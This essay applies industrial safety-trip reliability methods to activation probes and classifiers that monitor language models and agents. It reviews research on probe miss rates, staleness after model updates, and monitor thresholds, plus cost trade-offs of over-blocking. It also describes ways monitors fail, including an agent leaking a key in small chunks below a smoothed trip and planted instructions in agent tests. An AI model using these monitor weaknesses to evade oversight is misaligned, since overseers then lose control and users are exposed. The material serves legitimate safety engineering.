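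If healthy detectors miss 40% of releases and their hardware has a PFD of 0.0044, the combined probability of missing a release is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.403. Testing the hardware every week instead of every year would lower it to 0.400. ISA's report shows that coverage below 90% keeps the risk reduction factor below 10, too low for SIL 1, however good the hardware is.

For the agent service, the target PFD of 0.01 leaves little time for outages once the probe has used up its share.

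| Miss rate m | Largest a that still meets the target | Equivalent time per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 7.3 hours |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.7 hours |
| 0.008 | 0.002 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.01 | 0 | None |

The probe with an m of 0.014 fails even if it is always available, so its developers should work on m before availability.

Training on a wider range of demands reduces m, and so does a better rule for combining scores across tokens. A few harmful tokens in a long prompt barely change an average over thousands, so Kramár and colleagues designed the MultiMax probe, which keeps the highest score that any token gets on each of several learned measures. They found they needed both the new design and varied training data. Passing uncertain cases to a language model reduced errors further, and fewer than 10% of inputs needed it. Lowering the threshold also reduces m but causes more false trips.

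Shorter bypasses, monitoring the scoring software, and checking the probe whenever the guarded model changes also reduce a. The service's specification already requires a trip when a score is missing, so a crash of the scoring software causes false trips but does not increase a. A stale probe is more dangerous because it keeps returning plausible scores.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often model updates degrade probes. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, froze the probes, and retested them after twelve kinds of update. Duan scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Fine-tuning, which is further training, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory,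 did so in 1% to 3%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes degraded after fine-tuning for refusals but not after quantization alone. It used the dataset on which Duan's probes had degraded least, so a probe that still works after one round of fine-tuning may fail after another.

A stale probe rarely misses everything, so the formula overstates the harm. Duan set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and found that updates lowered the harmfulness probe's detection rate by a median of 10 percentage points. With that loss, a probe that was stale and unnoticed for one month a year would add about 0.1 × 1/12 ≈ 0.008 to the PFD, which is still most of the service's allowance.

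Staleness also differs from wear in when it begins. A valve fails at some unknown moment between tests, which is why λT is divided by 2. A probe goes stale when the model is updated, so it stays stale for the whole time until the next check. But the operator knows when the risk arises and can check the probe before anyone uses the updated model. Duan recommends a recheck after any fine-tuning. In the repair tests, realigning the activations was enough to fix the stale probes, without new labelled examples.

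### How good the failure data are

Even for hardware, λ is much less certain than the formula suggests. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, warns that values can differ by more than a factor of 10 between databases. *Uncertainties equipment reliability data and its impact on safety integrity system calculations* found fairly close agreement in its own case study and attributes this to strict reporting rules. However, it mentions other reporting regimes where site data varied by up to a factor of 100.

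The SIL band a valve falls in can depend on whose failure rate the engineer uses. exida's *My final element field failure data says 150 FITS* describes a correspondent's complaint that the firm's failure rates were far too high. The correspondent's own records gave 150 failures per billion hours for a valve assembly, while the lowest comparable figure in exida's tables was 480 and others were around 2,000. If all of these were hidden dangerous failures and the plant tested once a year, the PFD would be 0.0007 at a rate of 150 and 0.0088 at 2,000. The first is in the SIL 3 band and the second is near the bottom of SIL 2.

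Part of the trouble is the definition of a failure. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than plants have experienced. One reason is that manufacturers leave out systematic failures, which they do not regard as their responsibility. An analyst who classes a failure as systematic removes it from λ, but judging by exida's survey, another analyst might well have kept it.

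These disagreements are about events that somebody noticed. When a plant's trip misses a demand, people usually notice because petrol runs down the side of the tank or a relief valve lifts. Investigators then find the seized valve and record it. When a language model's trip misses a demand, the failure may go unnoticed, because the operator sees an ordinary finished task and the customer may never connect a later theft with that task.

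Field data on probes is hard to collect and easy to misread because missed trips can go unnoticed. Suppose a service's log for a month shows 45 correct trips, and a customer reports one leak. The apparent miss rate is 1 in 46, or about 2%. If five other leaks went unreported, the true rate is 6 in 51, or about 12%. The log would look the same in both cases, so the operator has to estimate the miss rate, m, by testing the trip on demands whose right answer is already known.

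## Reading danger from a model's activations

A float switch works because rising petrol lifts the float, whereas a probe learns all its behaviour from examples. The probe's miss rate therefore depends on which conversations the developers collected, how they labelled them, and how training turned those labels into scores.

### Training a probe

Developers run labelled conversations, some harmful and some harmless, through the guarded model and record the activations. They then fit one weight to each number in those activations. In the paper behind Anthropic's system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, score each token t as

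pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

This is the earlier probe formula without the average over tokens, with W for the weights and ψₜ for the activations at token t. The raw score zₜ is the logit, and a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a penalty, which for a score p is −log p on a harmful example and −log(1 − p) on a harmless one. On a harmless example, a score of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.9 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

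Developers also choose which layers to read. Kramár and colleagues used a single middle layer. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and more attacks succeeded when they used fewer layers. Using more layers may not help with unfamiliar attacks, though. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that first-layer probes did worst on a new set of attacks, but probes on the middle and last layers also missed more than half of them.

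A less obvious problem is that Anthropic's labels cover a whole exchange (the user's request and the model's reply), but a trip that can stop a reply halfway needs a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same question about storing solvents, then one moves on to nerve agents while the other stays with storage. Activations depend only on the text so far, so the opening tokens have identical activations in both exchanges and the probe must give them identical scores. But those tokens are labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The penalty is lowest at a score of 0.5, so the probe learns to give that score to an innocent question.

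### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each token its own weight in the penalty:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is a smoothed logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If the solvent question has a logit of −4 and the nerve-agent passage has +3, each token in the passage counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the question, so training barely penalises the question's low score. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, so training strongly penalises a confident false alarm. This suits a trip, because one flag is enough to stop the reply.

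The smoothing averages the logits of the last 16 tokens. If one token scores +20 and the other 15 score −2 each, the average is −0.6, so the single spike does not push the smoothed score above zero. In service, the software instead uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so it stores only one number.

To test these changes, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each change reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and the two together reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

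When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test used recorded attacks, so no attacker was adapting to the probe.

### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. The test set included ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and similar prompts with a harmful request before, after or among the code.

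If 50 harmful tokens score +10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the plain average is −0.9994. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but any one of the 900,000 harmless tokens could then cause a false alarm. The designs in the table are meant to balance missed detections against false alarms.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
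|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 8% | 31% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 5% | 1.7% | 32% | 2.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 2.0% |

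An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues attribute its poor performance on long prompts to false alarms, but at the threshold they used it raised none and missed 88% of the attacks, which looks more like dilution. Their rolling version takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at something like MultiMax. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

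The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so these results look better than they would for a trip that had to meet a strict miss rate. The rolling attention probe, which the team chose for further experiments, missed 9% of plain short attacks and 42% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 9% of the short attacks, but only 21% of the rewritten ones. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Still, all four miss rates are far above the 1% allowed for the fictional agent service.

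The argument for the probe is its price: it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers.

### Rules built from several concepts

A single score gives no reason for a trip. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a small neural network to detect 23 narrow concepts in the activations, such as making a threat, taxation or payment tools. Written rules then combine them. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

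threaten AND taxation

and the rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information, is

create content AND (tell someone to click or enter something OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

To produce training data for the detector, a language model wrote 300 short texts for each concept. The guarded model then revised each text under an instruction to think about the concept, and its activations were recorded as it wrote. An operator can later add or change a rule without retraining the detector, as long as the detector already covers the rule's concepts.

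When a rule fires, the operator can see which one and which tokens triggered each concept. The rules resemble a process engineer's cause-and-effect chart, which lists the readings that lead to each shutdown. A reviewer can also find mistakes in a rule before anyone runs it. For example, GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which also seems to cover a neutral guide to finding a polling station. A reviewer could not find such a mistake by reading the thousands of weights in a linear probe. But the concept detectors are themselves neural networks, so a reviewer who approves the rule still needs tests to show that the "threaten" detector responds to threats.

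Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier trained directly on activations from nine kinds of misuse. On harmless conversations about closely related subjects, the classifier raised false alarms 7% of the time on average, and 35% of the time for phishing. GAVEL averaged under 1%. A language model generated both the training texts and these test conversations, which probably made the task easier. On two collections of general conversations from other researchers, GAVEL's false-alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. Even the lower figure is eight times the agent service's limit of 1 task in 1,000. The monitoring adds only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 the model needs for each token.

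In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) try to make the detectors readable too. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. People can often name these features. GateWatch's rules join an average of 3.8 features with 3.5 logic gates and get 80.5% of answers right across 24 tasks, about one percentage point below a probe that uses all 16,000 features. The short rules also exposed shortcuts in the training data, which are hard to see in an ordinary probe. That accuracy is far too low for a trip, so for now the rules may be more useful for checking a dataset than for guarding a model.

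### What activations add to the text

The proof behind Gao's argument, that activations add nothing to the full text, takes only a few lines. Let O be all the text that the model has received or written so far, A the activations, and Y the event to predict. With a fixed model f,

A = f(O), so I(Y; A | O) = 0

The second expression means that A gives no information about Y beyond what O gives. Any rule h on the activations can be written as a rule on the text, h(f(O)).

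The proof is sound, but it applies less to practical safeguards than it might appear to. A reader with unlimited computation can run a complete copy of the guarded model, which a text filter that uses little compute can't do. The proof also requires O to include everything the model received. A filter that receives the user's message but not the developer's instructions or the web pages an agent has fetched has less information than the probe. As Gao points out, the result doesn't show that a real text classifier could match the probe with the same data and computing power.

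*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that used activations from the original run with monitors that used activations from a replay. In the replay, the same model processed a paraphrase, the same text in a different format, or the same conversation with an added system instruction. The monitors predicted whether a hint from the user had changed the model's answer, or whether planted instructions had led it to accept a code change.

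Monitors with the original activations reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the hint task, and the best replay came within 0.014 of the original AUC on both tasks. Paraphrasing lowered the AUC more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. So an investigator could recover most of the signal later by replaying a saved transcript, if the transcript keeps the exact wording. Every replay still used the guarded model's activations, so the experiment does not show that text alone is enough.

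Gao's own comparisons with text-based monitors gave mixed results. With thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms, adding activations to a text monitor that used only words raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%. The gain was smaller, from 61% to 72%, for predicting whether a model would refuse a request, where the text monitor also had forecasts from a larger language model. For agents exposed to planted instructions, activations did not help. Activations seem to add less when the text monitor is more capable, although three different tasks can't establish a trend.

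In practice, a probe's main advantage is that it takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Anthropic says its whole system, including the stronger stage, adds roughly 1% to computation.

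Probes can also give early warning. Gao's refusal monitor read the activations before the model began its reply, and it ranked requests better than the text monitor did (AUC 0.93 against 0.90). A text classifier can read the prompt just as early, but it has to do its own processing before it can give a result.

The evidence on data is weaker. When computing power is plentiful, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend asking the model whether a text is harmful. They consider plain probes reasonable when computing power is short in both training and use, and found that accuracy improved strongly with more examples. In a preliminary comparison, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed three commercial language models at detecting harmful requests, but only the probes had trained on that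 kind of data.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Wang and colleagues give the strongest reason to distrust a good test score. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, no probe detected more than 44% of the requests across 14 combinations of model and training set, and one detected none in one of the collections.

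To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also rephrased the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mainly learned how harmful requests in those datasets tend to be worded. They also responded to individual words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original tests.

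Wang and colleagues' conclusion that superficial learning is inherent to probing seems too strong. Each of their probes learned from one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 examples from each, so any difference in style between the two was enough to separate them. When prompted directly, the same families of models classified at least 96% of the requests correctly, so they could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but probes trained this way did not capture that distinction.

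Training probes on more varied data gives better results. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on a mixture of 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. On HarmBench, one of the collections on which Wang's probes had failed, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.81. David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The software discards the instruction before the model replies. Adding the instruction raised the AUC on HarmBench to 0.91 and the average across datasets by up to 4 points. An instruction to sort messages into unexplained classes "A" and "B" improved the AUC about as much as one that named the classes malicious and benign.

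Comparing these figures with Wang's takes some care because AUC measures only ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how many inputs passed a fixed threshold. A probe can rank well on new data and still miss most attacks if all its scores have shifted downwards. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and reached an average AUC above 0.91 on real datasets not seen in training. According to David and Fomin, those probes caught only 43% of cases when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor.

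Probes seem to transfer better to a new language than to a new style of attack. The probes for planted instructions in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* transferred well between English and Chinese, and GAVEL's detectors, trained in English, worked almost as well in Spanish and Mandarin. Larger training sets also narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar agent tasks.

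### Range, drift and response time

Before relying on a pressure transmitter, a process engineer checks the range over which it is accurate, how far its readings drift between calibrations, and how quickly it responds. A probe has rough equivalents of all three.

Range is the hardest to specify. At 14 bar, a transmitter built for 0 to 10 bar outputs its maximum reading or a fault signal, and the logic solver can recognise either. A probe has no such limits, so its score can look normal on an input unlike its training data. Google's averaging probe returned an ordinary low score for a prompt far longer than any it was trained on. Developers can list the conditions they have tested, such as prompt length, language and number of turns. Software can check some of these, and the agent service could treat a prompt longer than any tested one as a loss of signal. It has no simple way to check whether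 an attacker's wording is new.

For the same reason, calibration is less informative for a probe than for a transmitter. A transmitter that reads correctly at 2 bar and 8 bar is almost certainly about right at 5 bar, but a probe that detects two phrasings of a request may still miss a third that a person would consider halfway between them.

A probe's drift comes from updates to the model it guards. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that measuring the false-alarm rate at the probe's actual threshold catches most damaging updates, while checks on ranking miss most of them.

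Response time depends more on smoothing than on the calculation. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score +6, and the threshold is zero. A 16-token average then crosses the threshold at the fifth harmful token. That is fast enough for the agent service, where the shortest warning is a single call of perhaps 60 tokens. But an agent that leaked a key four tokens at a time, in separate calls, would never set off the trip.

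## Setting the threshold and paying for false trips

If the agent service lowers its probe's threshold, the trip catches more leaks but also stops more harmless tasks. Process engineers face a similar choice when they decide how far below a tank's rim to put a level switch. They treat false trips as a safety problem as well as an expense.

### Why false trips are dangerous

Engineers call a fault that causes a false trip a "safe" failure because it leaves the plant shut down. Hauge and colleagues warn that these failures still cause lost production, emissions from flaring (burning off gas that the stopped plant can't use) and a hazardous restart. During a restart, levels and temperatures pass through ranges that the plant rarely operates in, and operators do by hand much of what the control system normally does. In March 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery while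 operators were restarting a unit. That restart followed planned maintenance, whereas a restart after a false trip is unplanned.

Sudden shutdowns also strain equipment. Furnace tubes expand and contract more when they cool quickly and reheat than they do in steady running, and a fast-closing valve can send a pressure surge down the pipe.

Operators are also tempted to bypass a trip with a record of false alarms. Suppose a trip fires falsely once a week and operators bypass it for two hours each time while they investigate. It is then out of service for 2 of every 168 hours, or 1.2% of the time. If the required PFD is 0.01, those bypasses put the trip over the limit even if it never misses a demand while switched on.

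For a trip with a single sensor, logic solver and valve, the false-trip rate is simple to calculate. Hauge and colleagues write λSU for the rate of safe failures that nobody detects in time to prevent the trip. With no duplicate part to outvote the faulty one, each such failure shuts down the plant, so

false trips per hour = λSU(sensor) + λSU(logic solver) + λSU(valve)

If the sum is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, one trip would fire falsely about once in 38 years, but a plant with 200 such trips would have about five false trips a year. Testing more often lowers the PFD but not the false trip rate, because a false trip is obvious as soon as it happens.

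Most of a probe's false trips happen because it can't distinguish true demands from false ones, which Hauge and colleagues class as a design failure in a sensor. Broken parts rarely cause them. The number of false trips therefore depends on how many harmless tasks the probe reads and where the threshold is set.

A false trip that stops an agent halfway through moving a customer's database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had never started. Users can also bypass a trip by taking their work elsewhere. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude models partly because of safety interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If those users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the false trips have made them less safe.

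### How false alarms add up over a task

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tool call sounds low. But each of the agent service's tasks has 20 calls, and one alarm is enough to stop a task. If p is the false-alarm rate per call and the n calls are independent, the share of safe tasks that the trip stops is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

That is about 19,800 tasks a month, compared with 50 real demands, so a reviewer would see roughly 400 harmless tasks for every leak. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 110 hours a day. The trip would stop about 1% of tasks even at 0.05%, the share of production traffic that Anthropic's two-stage system flagged.

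The calls in a task are not really independent, because they share most of their text. If a customer asks the agent to write documentation for a password manager, every call in the task may score high. Gao gives the limits that hold whatever the dependence:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

| How false alarms fall across a task's 20 calls | Safe tasks stopped | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| If one call raises an alarm, all of them do | 0.1% | 1,000 |
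| Each call is independent | 1.98% | 19,800 |
| No task ever has more than one | 2% | 20,000 |

Independence is almost the worst case when p is this small. In the best case, a probe can wrongly flag 1 call in 1,000 and still meet the service's limit of 1,000 false trips a month, but in the worst case it can wrongly flag only 1 in 20,000, the rate given in the specification.

To find out where in this range the service falls, the developers have to run whole tasks and count how many of them trip, because testing the probe on more individual calls can't settle it.

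### Weighing a miss against a false trip

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p now be the probability that a task with a given score is a leak, L the cost of letting a leak through, and F the cost of a false trip. Letting the task continue costs pL on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p)F. Stopping is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > F / L

Suppose a leak costs the agent service $50,000 and a false trip costs $15 in review time and delay. F/L is then 0.0003, so it pays to stop any task whose chance of being a leak is about 1 in 3,300 or higher. Before the probe takes a reading, that chance is 1 in 20,000, so a score justifies a trip if it is at least six times as common among leaks as among safe tasks. Nearly every trip at that score is false, but the savings from stopping the rare leak cover the cost of the false trips.

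In practice, a developer would compare a few thresholds on test data. The table shows what a fictional probe might do in a month.

| Threshold | Leaks missed | False trips | Cost of leaks | Cost of false trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 200 | $250,000 | $3,000 | $253,000 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 1,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Low | 0.5 | 4,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 | $85,000 |
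| Very low | 0.25 | 20,000 | $12,500 | $300,000 | $312,500 |

The low threshold is the cheapest, but by a small margin. If a false trip cost $20 instead of $15, the medium threshold would be cheaper. If a false trip only sent the task to an automatic check that cost 50 cents, the very low threshold would be cheapest. The cost of a false trip therefore matters as much as the cost of a leak, and is probably easier to measure. Unfortunately, Gao's experiments did not include it.

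Process engineers would first set the required PFD from a tolerable accident rate, then look for a design whose false trips the plant can accept, rather than simply pick the cheapest row. The service's specification allows 0.5 missed leaks and 1,000 false trips a month. The medium threshold misses three times the allowed number of leaks, and the low one causes four times the allowed number of false trips. No threshold between them is likely to meet both limits, so the developers need a better probe, or a second stage that clears harmless tasks before they count as trips.

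The cost formula is of little use when a miss could be catastrophic. As L grows, the formula sets a lower threshold, so the trip stops tasks on weaker and weaker evidence until it blocks a whole subject.

### Setting a threshold from safe tasks

Gao works in the opposite order from process engineers, fixing the acceptable false-alarm rate first and then measuring how many unsafe cases the monitor still catches. The rule deals with dependence between calls by scoring whole tasks:

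1. Collect m independent safe tasks that played no part in training the probe.
2. Record the highest score that each task reached.
3. Sort these scores and set the threshold at the r-th highest.
4. Raise an alarm only when a new task scores above the threshold.

The rule uses the largest r that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence. If even r = 1 is too large, the sample can't support any threshold, and the monitor should not raise alarms.

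The case r = 1, where the threshold is the highest score in the sample, shows where the minimum sample size comes from. Imagine the score that exactly 5% of all safe tasks exceed. The highest score in the sample is a good enough threshold if it reaches that level. It falls short only if all m tasks score below the level, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. For this to be at most 5%, m must be at least 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. In general, for a false-alarm limit α and a permitted chance δ of being wrong,

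m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

A 10% limit requires at least 29 safe tasks, a 1% limit at least 299, and the agent service's 0.1% limit at least 2,995. With 10,000 safe tasks, the service could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the highest, and the lower threshold would catch more leaks.

The service has plenty of tasks to choose from, but someone has to check that the sample is safe. An unchecked sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 7 chance of containing a real leak. If the probe works, that leak probably has the highest score in the sample. The rule would then set the threshold at the leak's score, and the trip would not fire on any similar leak that scored no higher.

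The tasks also have to be independent and typical of those the trip will monitor in service. If all 3,000 came from three customers, they would give much less assurance than 3,000 independent tasks. The rule bounds only the average rate of false alarms, so one customer could still suffer far more than others. It also doesn't show how many leaks the trip will catch.

### Gao's four experiments

Gao tried the rule in four settings, with false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. Before looking at how the monitors performed at their thresholds, Gao required each to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both limits, but none did.

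The first setting used text inputs that were either high-stakes or not. In the second, a monitor predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, would refuse a request, before the model wrote its first word. Both used existing datasets whose earlier results Gao had seen.

The third setting used AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing ordinary work. The agent was the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the planted text arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's choices vary from run to run. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe run set off the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe run did. Most cases with unsafe runs also had safe ones, so one case could count as both.

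In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the same model worked in a browser on customer-management software, and the monitor predicted whether the task would fail.

Gao ranks monitors by AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Setting and monitor | Safe cases used to set the threshold | AUROC | Detected / false alarms at the 5% limit | Detected / false alarms at the 10% limit |
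|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text and activations | 69 | 0.96 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 372 | 0.93 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the final token | 100 | 0.80 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 100 | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations at the final token | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

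The monitor that used average activations on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. This can happen when a few safe tasks score higher than the unsafe ones. Suppose 8 out of 100 safe tasks score higher than all 100 unsafe tasks, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. A random unsafe task then scores higher than a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most 5 safe tasks has to be above every unsafe task's score, so it catches none of them.

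Part of the gap in Gao's experiment also arises because the AUROC compared individual runs, whereas the threshold came from the highest score over up to ten runs of each case. The highest safe score tends to rise with more runs, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated the results using only the first run of each case, a monitor that read only the text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 when all runs counted. An operator whose agent never retries a task would therefore need a new threshold, and might get better results.

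The final-token monitor failed differently. Its 10% threshold was the fifth-highest score from 100 safe calibration cases, which should have kept the true false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In the test, it gave false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe run (18.7%). If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%. The test used different user tasks, and apparently they differed enough that the bound did not hold. An operator who sets a threshold using one month's customers could have the same problem the next month.

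The browser experiment set no threshold because it had too little independent data. Its test produced 2,237 scored actions, but they came from a small number of task templates. Only 23 independent safe templates were available to set the threshold, and the rule required 29 even for a 10% limit. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, so reporting only its false alarm rate would have made it look perfect.

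The high-stakes monitor, by contrast, raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the test inputs, well below the 5% allowed. Its threshold was set using just 69 safe inputs and had to be the highest score among them. A larger sample might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more high-stakes inputs.

Training a probe for the range of false-alarm rates it will use might help more than training it for AUROC. When Gao tried this on the refusal data, the activation monitor's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A separate attempt at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had also seen the test results by then, so this is only weak evidence.

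These experiments are too small to show that activation monitors fail in general, and Gao does not claim this. Catching 0 of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases on AgentDojo but got 38, and had required 29 safe test templates in the browser experiment but got 28. Both agent experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than the agents companies now sell, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered detection only slightly. The results do show how a monitor with a good AUROC can be useless as a trip.

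### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard for a related model, Claude Opus 5, also starts with a probe on activations, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Choosing a threshold raises the same questions whether a classifier reads activations or text.

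*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's classifiers. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch.

The gap between a tank's level switch and its rim is also a margin. Anthropic's margin allows for uncertainty about a request's purpose and gives some protection against attackers. An attacker who finds wording that lowers the score a little may get answers only to requests in the margin, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

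Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups and aims to block the two most dangerous, which include writing malware and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). It allows many requests in the low-risk group, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. The last group is harmless work such as debugging and installing security updates, where it counts any block as a likely false positive.

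This grouping makes false-trip rates hard to compare. If a security analyst asks for help finding a well-known flaw and the classifier blocks the request as designed, the analyst still doesn't get an answer. A specification should count that block as a false trip, or at least report it separately. Otherwise a developer could lower the false-trip rate by adding to the list of requests it intends to block.

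The margin soon grew. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, programmers faced more false trips for little extra protection, although the change may have helped return the model to service.

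Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The earlier release benefited people who used Fable 5 for other work, but the blocking mostly hurt doctors and biology students.

Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful biology requests, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would have missed dangerous requests more often. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, so most of the improvement seems to have come from distinguishing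 harmless requests more accurately. If nearly all biology requests fell back at launch and the mix of requests stayed the same, around 15% would still fall back after the change.

### Measured rates and complaints

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts both correct and false trips. It is also an average that includes users who never mention biology or security, so a biologist's rate would have been far higher.

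The effect varied across outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted responses to the weaker model. Its combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards intervened in about 15% of tasks if the score is a plain average. None of these figures is a clean false-positive rate, since some of the questions may touch on subjects that Anthropic means to block.

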